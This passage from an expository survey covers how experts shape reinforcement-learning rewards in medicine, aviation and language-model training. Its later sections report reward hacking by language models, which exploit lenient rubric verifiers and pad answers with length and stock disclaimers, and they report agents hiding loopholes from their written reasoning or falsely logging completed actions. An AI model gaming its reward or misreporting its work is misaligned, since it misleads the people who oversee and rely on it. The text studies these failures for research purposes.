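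Booth and colleagues note that people untrained in the method made the same mistake in earlier research by Knox and Stone. A doctor who rates a patient's condition out of ten at every step would be supplying this kind of number. Even if every rating were medically sound, an agent that added them up might learn to keep patients in fairly good condition instead of curing them.

### Survival or physiology

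The goal of a treatment agent is open to argument. The AI Clinician's only reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Survival matters most, but this reward treats all survivors alike and does not indicate which dose made the difference. When survival is measured also matters. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) based the survival reward in their comparison on survival to discharge from intensive care. They argue that an agent penalised for a death 60 days after discharge could wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake. A doctor might reply that some of those patients were discharged too early, which a reward that stops at discharge cannot reflect.

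Many developers therefore reward changes in the patient's physiology during the stay. The usual measure is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which gives each of six organ systems a score from 0 (normal) to 4. Clinicians know the scale well, but they designed it to describe how ill patients are, and it has flaws as a target. *TECM* (2025) gives the example of platelets, which help blood clot. Counts of 102 and 149 both score 1, while a count of 99 scores 2. An agent would lose a point for a trivial fall from 102 to 99 but not for one from 149 to 102.

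A more serious flaw is that part of the score depends on the treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that SOFA scores the circulation by the dose of vasopressor. This is reasonable for describing a patient, since only very ill people need a high dose. But on the original scale, a high dose scores 4, while low blood pressure without the drug scores only 1. An agent rewarded for lowering the score could take three points off it by stopping the drug, even if the patient's blood pressure then collapsed. Other organs would probably deteriorate later and raise the score again, so whether the agent gained overall would depend on the discount factor. The benchmark's reward function also penalizes using too much vasopressor, which gives the agent another reason to avoid the drug.

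Other developers combine survival and physiology, and then have to decide how much each is worth. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives 15 points for survival, deducts 15 for death and 10 for breaking a sepsis guideline, and adds at each step

$$r=-0.025\,I-0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA}-2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

I is 1 if the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed, and Δ is the change since the last step. Lactate often builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The tanh function keeps the last term between −2 and 2, so lactate cannot outweigh survival.

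A clinician could check this formula if someone put it in plain language. A one-unit rise in lactate lowers the reward by about 1.5 points, as much as a 12-point worsening in the SOFA score, which is half the scale. Judging whether that weighting is sensible requires medical knowledge but no knowledge of machine learning.

The cap on lactate also has the side effect that a sudden deterioration followed by a slow recovery scores better than steady good health. If lactate rises by four units in a single step, the agent loses 2 points. If it then falls by one unit in each of the next four steps, the agent gains 6.1, leaving it 4.1 points ahead with the patient's lactate back where it started. This is only arithmetic, and an agent may have no practical way to cause such a spike. But a doctor told only that the reward function penalises rising lactate would have no reason to suspect this problem.

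There is a standard way to prevent such gains. The developers give each state a health score Φ and reward the agent for the change in it, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole trajectory, the intermediate scores cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

With a discount factor of 1, the agent gets no net reward for a patient who gets worse and then recovers. Xu and colleagues use a reward of this form, written by a language model, and subtract a penalty for intensive treatment. They also make the health score fade with time to discourage unnecessarily long stays, but this makes the final condition of a patient who needs a long stay count for less.

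They tested it on records of sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. They concluded that rewards combining survival and physiology encouraged a kind of reward hacking, in which the agent collected points by keeping patients stable without making them better. The evidence is indirect, because the team inferred this from low scores, some of which came from a reward function written by another language model. In sepsis, the policy trained on the survival reward had an estimated value of −45.3, compared with −13.1 for the physiological reward, −17.7 for the combination and −12.4 for the team's own reward. Yet in patients who survived, all four policies matched the doctors' treatment at between 25% and 28% of steps. A different scoring function might well have ranked the policies differently.

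Clinicians took part in this project by checking which measurements the language model had selected and why. This check is useful, but the weights given to those measurements matter just as much. A doctor could judge the weights more easily from examples, such as two patients' trajectories and the total reward each would receive.

### Learning from comparisons

If experts are better at judging examples than at judging formulas, developers can ask them to judge examples and have a program work out the formula. In preference learning, an expert sees two trajectories and says which is better. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that people find such comparisons easier than giving scores, and that their answers vary less. Someone giving scores has to remember what a 7 meant an hour ago, and their standard tends to drift.

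The program needs a model of how an expert chooses. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B depends on the difference between their total rewards:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_A-G_B)/\beta}}$$

G_A and G_B are the totals, and β describes how inconsistent the expert is. Suppose the true totals for two landing sequences are −20 and −22. If β is 1, a controller will prefer the first sequence 88% of the time. The figure is 50% when the totals are equal, 73% when they differ by one point and 98% when they differ by four. A less consistent controller, with a β of 4, will prefer the first sequence only 62% of the time when the difference is two points.

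Learning runs this calculation backwards. The program starts with a guess at the reward function, predicts the expert's choices, and adjusts the guess to reduce

$$L=-\sum\ln P(\text{the choice the expert made})$$

The controller's choice adds 0.13 to the sum if the program gave it a probability of 88%, and 2.13 if the program gave it only 12%. Confident mistakes therefore have the most influence on the next guess.

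Only differences between the sequences' point totals affect the result, so adding 100 points to every total would not change the controller's choices. Comparisons can therefore teach a program which of two runs is better, but not whether either is acceptable. An air traffic instructor comparing two unsafe runs by Falcon would have to prefer one, and the record would not show that both deserved to fail.

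### Growing and reading a reward tree

Most systems store the learned reward function in a neural network, which an expert cannot read. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) proposes a decision tree instead. Each branch ends in a number, which is the reward for a step that meets the conditions along that branch, whereas the trees in the previous section ended in actions.

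*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) applies the idea to simulated fast jets, using a program that builds a tree in four stages.

1. It gives each trajectory an estimated total that fits the comparisons as well as possible.
2. It spreads each total evenly over the trajectory's steps. The reward for a branch is the average over all the steps that fall into it.
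3. It adds conditions one at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted.
4. It removes conditions that contribute too little to justify a larger tree.

Consider two flights of 20 steps with estimated totals of −10 and −60, or −0.5 and −3 per step. The program tries a condition that separates low flying from the rest. The first flight spent one step at low altitude and the second spent four, so the reward for flying low is

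$$\frac{1\times(-0.5)+4\times(-3)}{5}=-2.5$$

The same calculation gives −1.64 for the remaining 35 steps. The new rewards add up to about −33.7 for the first flight and about −36.3 for the second. The tree now correctly predicts that the expert prefers the first flight, so the condition is worth considering. But with only two flights, any other difference between them would have worked as well, so the program needs many comparisons.

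The jets had three tasks: to turn and follow another aircraft, to chase one that flew erratically, and to approach a runway. No pilot took part in the comparisons. Bewley and colleagues considered it too costly and complicated to collect enough data from pilots, so they wrote a formula for each task and had a computer prefer whichever flight the formula scored higher. For the chase, the formula was

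$$R=-\bigl(|d-20|+10\,\theta+5\,|\text{roll}|+100\,[\text{altitude}<50]\bigr)$$

where d is the distance to the other aircraft and θ the angle between its direction and the jet's nose. The last term deducts 100 points whenever the jet is below an altitude of 50. The researchers spent several hours adjusting the three formulas until the resulting behaviour looked reasonable, and they cite this difficulty as a reason to learn rewards from people.

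The program received 1,000 comparisons of 200 flights. The researchers then measured how much worse an agent flew when it trained on the learned reward instead of the true formula. On their scale, 0 means no worse and 1 means as bad as flying at random.

| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

These are medians of ten attempts. The trees did slightly worse than the networks, but they had only about 20 branches and a person could inspect them. The best tree for the chase had 17. It included the altitude limit of 50, and the agent broke that limit in only eight of 500 flights. The tree had not found the ideal distance of 20; the shortest distance in any of its conditions was 43.3. It also used measurements that were not in the formula, such as closing speed, and one of its rewards was based on one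 step of one flight.

An expert can also trace a reward back to the flights that produced it. The low reward for flying below 50 came from 30 steps in four flights. In 49 comparisons, one of these four was paired with a flight that had reached the neighbouring branch of the tree, and the computer ranked the second flight higher every time. If a pilot disputed the reward, the developers could show the pilot those flights.

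A reward tree is still harder to read than it looks. Each number is the reward for a single step, so a pilot who checks whether each one seems fair may make the same mistake as the participants in the grid game.

Real pilots would also be less consistent than a formula. To allow for this, the researchers made the computer sometimes choose wrongly, and performance did not drop much until about 20% of choices were wrong. They also tested a judge that gave more weight to the end of a flight, and the method still worked well. Both results are encouraging, but a pilot's errors may be systematic. For example, a pilot may consistently prefer a familiar technique, and the tree would then include that preference as if it were part of flying well.

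### Comparisons made by people

Bewley and Lecue originally used both human and synthetic feedback on four standard test problems. A later drone experiment suggests how much human choices can differ from a formula's. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to fly continuous vertical loops using one person's choices between pairs of simulated clips. The person looked at 1,064 pairs, could not choose in 64 cases, and called some of the others a tie. The whole process, including training, took less than five hours. The agent then flew the loops with a real drone.

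The same person had previously written a reward function for the manoeuvre that rewarded speed around the circle and penalised leaving its plane or giving jerky commands. The person's choices matched this function in 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), excluding ties. Random choices would have matched about half the time. Merk and colleagues conclude that hand-written rewards fail to capture what people value in a manoeuvre, such as smoothness and timing.

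That is plausible, but the figure has other possible explanations. The clips lasted only 1.25 seconds, and the program selected many pairs because its reward models disagreed on them, so the choices were unusually hard. The researchers do not report showing the same pairs twice to measure how consistently the person answered. If the person repeated their earlier answer only 70% of the time, inconsistency would explain much of the mismatch. The person was also a developer, not a pilot. Merk and colleagues plan to study how much independent judges agree.

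They also point out that a person watching a clip can see the shape of a loop but not how fast the drone is rotating or how much energy it is using, and that the impression depends on the camera angle. The same limit would apply to pilots, who feel a hard turn in a cockpit but not when comparing videos, and so may prefer a flight that would have been physically punishing to sit through.

Engineers at Turkish Aerospace developed an agent that recovers a jet trainer from a dangerous attitude, and tried several reward schemes. According to *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the company's domain experts compared the results and judged the agent's recoveries better than those of classical control methods. Because these experts worked for the developer, a comparison by outside pilots who did not know which system was flying would be more convincing.

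### When experts disagree

Two good pilots may want different things from a chase, one a quick response and the other a smooth flight. Comparisons make it easy to pool their answers, because the pilots do not have to agree on a scoring system first. But pooling can hide the disagreement. If six pilots prefer flight A and four prefer flight B, the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 fits this with a difference in reward of

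$$\ln\frac{6}{4}\approx 0.41$$

If six of ten pilots prefer A and four prefer B, the resulting number is the same as if all ten were nearly indifferent and each chose A 60% of the time. The choice hardly matters if the pilots are nearly indifferent, but if they are split, four of them may strongly object to A.

Majority preferences can also be inconsistent when every pilot is consistent. Suppose one pilot ranks three flights A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three pilots prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce these majorities, because A would need a higher total reward than B, B than C, and C than A.

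*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) trains a separate reward model for each evaluator, has the models vote on pairs of trajectories, and trains a final reward model on the results. Voting prevents one erratic evaluator from distorting the outcome, but it also overrules a minority that may have noticed something important, such as a single pilot who thinks a flight is dangerous. Bewley and colleagues suggest learning a separate reward tree for each expert and comparing them. If one pilot's tree penalises flying below 50 and another's does not, the two pilots have a specific difference to discuss.

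*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes a system that, when a clinician overrides its recommendation, records the clinician's choice as preferred to its own. Clinicians would therefore not have to make special comparisons. The system gives more weight to clinicians with higher estimated capability, but weights all clinicians equally for the first four to eight weeks. It later checks whether the preferred treatments led to better outcomes.

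This would produce a lot of data cheaply, but physicians in the mock intensive care ward also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. An agent that learned from those decisions would move towards the doctors' usual doses, even when its own were better. Doctors can also override recommendations for non-medical reasons. The proposed reward model accounts for how each patient's care is paid for. This could help separate medical reasons from financial ones, but it could also teach the system that the right treatment depends on the insurer.

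### Judging the outcome or the decision

An expert who compares two patients' trajectories usually knows how they ended, and luck affects the ending. Suppose good treatment saves 85% of patients and poor treatment saves 75% of similar patients. Take one patient from each group and prefer whichever survived. Leaving out pairs with the same outcome, the share of comparisons that favour the poor treatment is

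$$\frac{0.75\times0.15}{0.75\times0.15+0.85\times0.25}\approx 35\%$$

This is well above the 20% of wrong choices that the fast-jet program tolerated. More data can compensate for luck, because the good treatment still comes out ahead more often, but not for differences in how ill the patients were at the start.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* describes a reward function that depends heavily on outcomes. A language model read the discharge summaries of intensive care patients and rated each stay from 1 to 5. A program then turned the ratings into comparisons and learned a reward function from them. Three clinicians independently rated 150 of the summaries, and the model's ratings matched theirs about as closely as the clinicians' ratings matched one another (a weighted kappa of 0.91 versus 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

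Some of that agreement comes from the scale. Patients who died can receive only a 1 or a 2 and survivors only a 3, 4 or 5, so a reader who knows whether a patient survived has only two or three scores to choose from. The scale also always ranks a patient who received excellent care and died below one who received poor care and survived. A rapid death earns a 1 and a slow, irreversible decline a 2, which could teach an agent to prefer a prolonged death, and specialists in end-of-life care might well object to that.

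The learned reward captures more than survival. The table shows how strongly it and other common rewards correlate with three outcomes. NEWS2 is a score that hospitals calculate from vital signs to detect deterioration.

| Reward | Days without organ support | Death in hospital | Amount of vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | −0.30 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | −0.15 |
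| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | −0.08 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.48 | −0.17 |

Patients with a high learned reward spent more days without machines or drugs to support their organs, and received less vasopressor. The learned reward was linked to survival slightly less strongly than the survival reward was. The researchers acknowledge that these figures, which describe past patients, do not establish that an agent trained on the learned reward would treat anyone better. Patients who need little vasopressor are also usually less ill.

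Experts can instead judge the decision by what was known at the time. Stewards do this when they ask who caused a collision rather than who lost a place because of it. Xu and colleagues argue that a training signal for treatment should depend only on information available when the decision is made. Researchers could hide the end of each record from the experts, or have them apply written criteria, as developers do with rubrics for language models. But an expert who cannot see the result can judge by little except normal practice, and would probably reject even a useful long loop in the airport example. Experts' judgements of decisions are therefore better for ruling out clear errors than for finding improvements on current practice, which requires evidence of outcomes.

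### Learning from imperfect demonstrations

Developers can also ask experts to demonstrate a task and reward the agent for doing the same. Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, did this at Turkish Aerospace to build a training aid for pilots. Company test pilots flew loops, rolls and other manoeuvres in a simulator. The engineers recorded the aircraft's roll, climb angle, heading and speed over time, and rewarded the agent for staying close to the recorded values. For each of the four, the reward was

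$$1-\frac{e}{1+e}=\frac{1}{1+e}$$

where e is the scaled difference from the recording. A perfect match earns 1, and an error of 1 earns half as much. A further penalty for abrupt changes in the controls discouraged the agent from shaking the aircraft.

The agent can only be as good as the recording, and the pilots' flights contained small irregularities. The engineers had only one recording of each manoeuvre, because test pilots' time in an advanced simulator is expensive. With several, they could have taken an average. Averaging n flights would reduce random irregularities by a factor of √n, so four flights would halve them, but it would not remove a habit that a pilot repeats every time.

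The engineers instead used their knowledge of flight to draw ideal versions. In their ideal loop, the wings stay level while the climb angle increases at a steady rate. Agents trained on these versions flew more smoothly but seemed less human. Which style is better depends on the purpose. A student may benefit from seeing a perfect loop, or may learn more from one with the small corrections a real pilot has to make. The engineers treated the irregularities as noise, but a pilot might recognise some of them as good technique.

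Imperfect demonstrations are a bigger problem in medicine, where nobody can specify the ideal treatment. Methods that infer a goal from doctors' behaviour usually assume the behaviour is close to optimal, but doctors differ in skill, follow different hospital protocols and treat very different patients. Asking experts to compare performances avoids part of this problem, because people can recognise a better performance than they can produce. A test pilot can prefer a loop smoother than any they have flown, and the agent can then learn to fly it.

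## Expert-written rubrics as rewards for language models

A pilot can prefer one loop to another without explaining why, which leaves the program to infer the reasons. Experts can also write their reasons down in a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for scoring an answer. Developers use rubrics to train language models in fields such as medicine, where no program can simply check whether an answer is right. A second language model, called the verifier, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

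### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for one answer as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the verifier judges that the answer meets it and 0 if not. A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid, so the answer earns those points by leaving it out.

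Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. A physician writes three criteria for grading answers. One answer warns about bleeding and suggests paracetamol, naproxen or aspirin instead. Another gives the same warning and tells the patient to ask a pharmacist for a safer painkiller.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer with three drugs | Answer with pharmacist |
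|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | 5 | Met | Met |
| Names paracetamol as an alternative | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends taking ibuprofen | −4 | Not met | Not met |
| Reward | | 12/12 = 1.00 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

The answer with three drugs meets the wording of the paracetamol criterion but not its purpose, because the patient could easily choose naproxen or aspirin, which also raise the risk of bleeding.

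During training, the language model writes several answers to each question (16 in Mahmoud and colleagues' study). The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average and makes the above-average answers more likely. If the group contained only these two answers, the model would learn to give the dangerous one.

The physician could add a criterion with a weight of −5 for recommending another anti-inflammatory drug. The dangerous answer would then score 12/17, or 0.71, and the cautious one 14/17, or 0.82. But the physician has to think of this mistake before training starts.

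### Who writes the criteria

Experts have written several large sets of rubrics. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and 182 legal and financial professionals contributed to PRBench. The 38 experts who worked on a third set, ProfBench, were not allowed to use language models. All three sets are tests for finished models. Training requires rubrics for many thousands of questions, and developers usually have language models write them.

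Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on physicians' criteria, using about 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing. The model scored 34.8% when trained with the physicians' criteria, 35.9% with criteria that a language model wrote after seeing a reference answer, and 32.0% with criteria written without one. It scored 23.9% when the reward was based on one overall mark per answer.

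Physicians may still contribute even when a model writes the criteria, since much of their knowledge may reach those criteria through the reference answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a test in which judges became about 27% more accurate when expert criteria replaced model-written ones. Gunjal and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, both to supply the reward and to mark HealthBench answers, so their scores could include points that a more careful marker would not award.

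In a smaller trial, *Autorubric* (2026) used expert-curated criteria for following instructions. The average score on 81 test questions rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers picked the best of ten versions on those same questions, which inflates the result.

### Points the verifier should have refused

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied what happens when training exploits the verifier's mistakes. They used physicians' criteria only for testing and took their training criteria from RubricHub, a collection of about 110,000 questions. Models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote those criteria (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *RubricHub*). The models drafted lists from each question and a sample answer, merged them, and added harder criteria by studying the best answers. Medical questions have more than 30 criteria each on average. The experiment therefore tests rubrics as rewards,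 but not how well physicians write them.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three leading models from different companies marked the same answers but had no influence on training.

A disagreement with the panel can mean that the verifier has misapplied a criterion. To find out how much of the model's progress came from such errors, the researchers calculated an exploitation rate:

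$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

N_k is 1 if the verifier now credits a criterion that it did not credit 25 training steps earlier. J_k is 1 if all three panel members say the answer fails that criterion. If the verifier newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members say the answer fails 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise under the weak verifier.

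These percentages cover only newly credited criteria, so they don't mean that 65% of the whole reward was undeserved. The rate could also rise because genuine improvements become rarer late in training. But the answers did get worse on HealthBench, where the model trained with the weak verifier improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier finished at 31.6%.

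Medical experts had marked about 3,200 criteria on answers from older GPT-4 models. Measured against their marks, the weak verifier scored 76.3 out of 100, the strong one 80.2 and the panel's unanimous verdict 80.5. Training reinforces whatever answers the verifier overrates, so a verifier that scores only about four points lower on ordinary answers can still be a poor source of reward.

A language model sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three types. The examples here apply them to the warfarin question.

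| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 36.0% | Warns about both ibuprofen and aspirin | Warns about ibuprofen only |
| Unstated content | 34.6% | Tells the patient to seek help if stools turn black | Lists black stools as a sign of bleeding but doesn't say what to do |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | Names bleeding as the danger | Says that the two drugs interact |

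The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A rubric writer can reduce partial credit by splitting a compound criterion into two. No wording is likely to prevent all three errors, because a verifier that matches loosely can do so however a criterion is worded.

### When a better verifier was not enough

Even a perfect verifier can check only what is in the rubric. To look for gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier against the original model's. The panel's models chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were shown the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they were not. They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7.

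| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers contained more claims, including more false ones. In a sample of the training rubrics, criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. No criterion had a negative weight. During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimer criteria, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can meet many of these with a stock sentence about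 seeing a doctor.

The judges without the rubric also had criteria. Their instructions told them to count false claims and to mark down long lists with several errors, which favours short answers. These judges were language models, and nobody asked physicians which answers they preferred. The result shows that the rubric and a reasonable general standard lead to opposite preferences, though physicians might strike a different balance between them.

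HealthBench's physicians also wrote mostly about what to include, but less so, putting 22.5% of the weight on things to avoid. The conflict was milder on HealthBench questions. Excluding ties, judges given the physicians' criteria preferred the trained model 68% of the time, while judges without them preferred the original 57% of the time. This is encouraging for physicians as rubric writers, but the model had never trained on their criteria, and training on them might expose gaps too.

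### Criteria that make up for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on RubricHub's medical questions. After training, its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, which practising clinicians wrote to assess whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model marked the answers in both cases. The paper attributes much of the decline to adding up separate points for each criterion, which lets a model make up for missing the crucial decision by meeting easier criteria.

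The trained model answered the one-sentence prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion is that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in a long text. Cutting the answers by 42% did not change the second score, so length alone was not the cause.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

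Their remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only by meeting all of them. Suppose a group has two criteria worth one point each, the right decision about urgency, which the model gets right 20% of the time, and a reminder to drink fluids, which it includes 95% of the time. If the two are independent, the expected reward is

$$2\times p_{\text{urgency}}\times p_{\text{fluids}}$$

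A small improvement in the urgency decision now raises the reward by 1.9 times the improvement, while a small improvement in the reminder raises it by only 0.4 times. When the points are added together, equal improvements in the two raise the reward equally.

The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score for right decisions from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the other score, but this is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping creates compound requirements, and verifiers often give undeserved partial credit on these. Grouping therefore probably needs a strong verifier to work well.

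### Leaving criteria out at random

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe reward hacking as overfitting to one brittle version of a rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to prevent this by ignoring a random share of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time. All answers to the same question are scored on the same subset, so their rewards remain comparable.

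Models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as verifier. A stronger model then marked their answers to new questions. The table gives the marks for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Dropout | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult HealthBench questions | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Difficult HealthBench questions | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
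| Research questions in science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Research questions in science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. A developer who stopped training at the peak would get nearly the same results without dropout, but couldn't identify the peak from the verifier's scores, which keep rising. The gains were uneven across model sizes, and each setting was run only once. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

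Repeated criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same requirement and the program drops each with a probability of one half, it drops both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved results further. An alternative method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most did worse than ordinary training.

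Dropout cannot supply a missing criterion. In the warfarin example, a random subset of the original three would never penalise naproxen.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a way to choose when to stop training. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. Under the weak verifier, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The method needs no outside judge, but it cannot reveal a gap in the rubric, because the comparison answers follow the same rubric.

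### Clinical agents that ask too few questions

A rubric usually scores a finished answer, but a doctor also has to decide what to ask and when to stop asking. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a medical language model to do this with simulated patients. Their reward is not a rubric. It is a value U, set by hand for each combination of action and true condition, minus a small charge for each of n questions:

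$$R=U-0.03\,n$$

In the diagnostic task, the best possible strategy uses 3.9 questions on average. Training raised the agent's average reward from 0.251 to 0.285, while the average number of questions it asked fell from 2.5 to 1.8. Its reward for high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098, but the test included only two such patients, so this figure is only illustrative. For one of them, the best strategy was to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, which earned a reward of 0.83. The trained agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient, which earned 0.17.

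Without the charge for questions, those two outcomes are worth 0.95 and 0.20, a difference of 0.75. Suppose that one more question would correct this mistake in every high-risk patient but help nobody else. High-risk patients were two of the 60 in the test, so asking everyone would gain an average of

$$\frac{2}{60}\times0.75=0.025$$

and cost 0.03. The reward therefore favours not asking. A physician who learned that 25 questions cost as much as one undertreated emergency could object to that before training.

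Something similar happened with prescription refill requests. After Murphy and Saenz trained the model on good examples, it asked an average of 2.8 questions. Reinforcement learning then cut this to 1.3 and raised the average reward from 0.318 to 0.431, but the reward for the seven high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

As a remedy, the researchers gave extra credit during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In the diagnostic task, the average reward rose to 0.313, but the reward for high-risk patients was 0.157, about where it had started, and the agent still asked only 2.1 questions. In a third task, choosing a dose of a blood thinner, the best strategy is to ask about three questions. The agent asked 1.2 with a low credit, 2.7 with a medium one and 4.1 with a high one. In the refill task, the credit made little difference by the end of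 training.

### What authors can foresee

An experienced physician can predict many of the ways a medical answer can go wrong, such as recommending a needless risky test or burying urgent advice. Rubric writers can also search for loopholes deliberately, as one participant did when checking a robot's rules by imagining that it wanted to get caught. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that it is bad, and a third revises the rubric until the answer loses points. In one case the rubric's only criterion was naming the capital of France, so an answer that correctly named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Physicians could write the bad answers instead,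 though the study did not try this.

It is much harder to predict how a particular verifier will err. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that a verifier can still credit a criterion after researchers delete the passage that earned it. A physician who reads only the criterion has no way to suspect this. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that, late in ordinary training, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. A rubric's author could not easily have guessed this either. GT Sophy's developers likewise discovered the loopholes in their rules about blame only by racing the trained agents.

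Some of this inspection can be automated. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test setting in which researchers plant known biases in a verifier, and a program that looks for signs of hacking in the answers produced during training. *MetaRubric* uses the model's mistakes to revise criteria during training.

Physicians could do the same by periodically reading a sample of answers, although fluent answers can mislead people too. Developers could direct them to the criteria whose scores are rising fastest. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, scores rose fastest for safety disclaimers. A physician would need to read only a few answers to see whether the warnings fitted the patient or had become standard text.

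## People reviewing the work of language models and agents

A physician can read a single medical answer in a few minutes. But language models also work as agents that write code, search websites and run programs for hours. The written records of what they did, called trajectories, are hard to review partly because they are long, even though anyone can read them. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research, each containing reward hacking (most of which the researchers had inserted). The median record had more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was a hack. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about twelve hours to read it.

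Reviewers rely partly on the agent's own account of its work, because the record mixes its commands and the computer's responses with its reasoning, summaries and final report. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in which a person ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket, and believed it, although the basket in the browser contained two. The agent's account can also mislead by leaving something out. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) deals with models that exploit a loophole without mentioning it in their written reasoning, which makes the exploit hard to catch by reading the text.

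### Training on human approval

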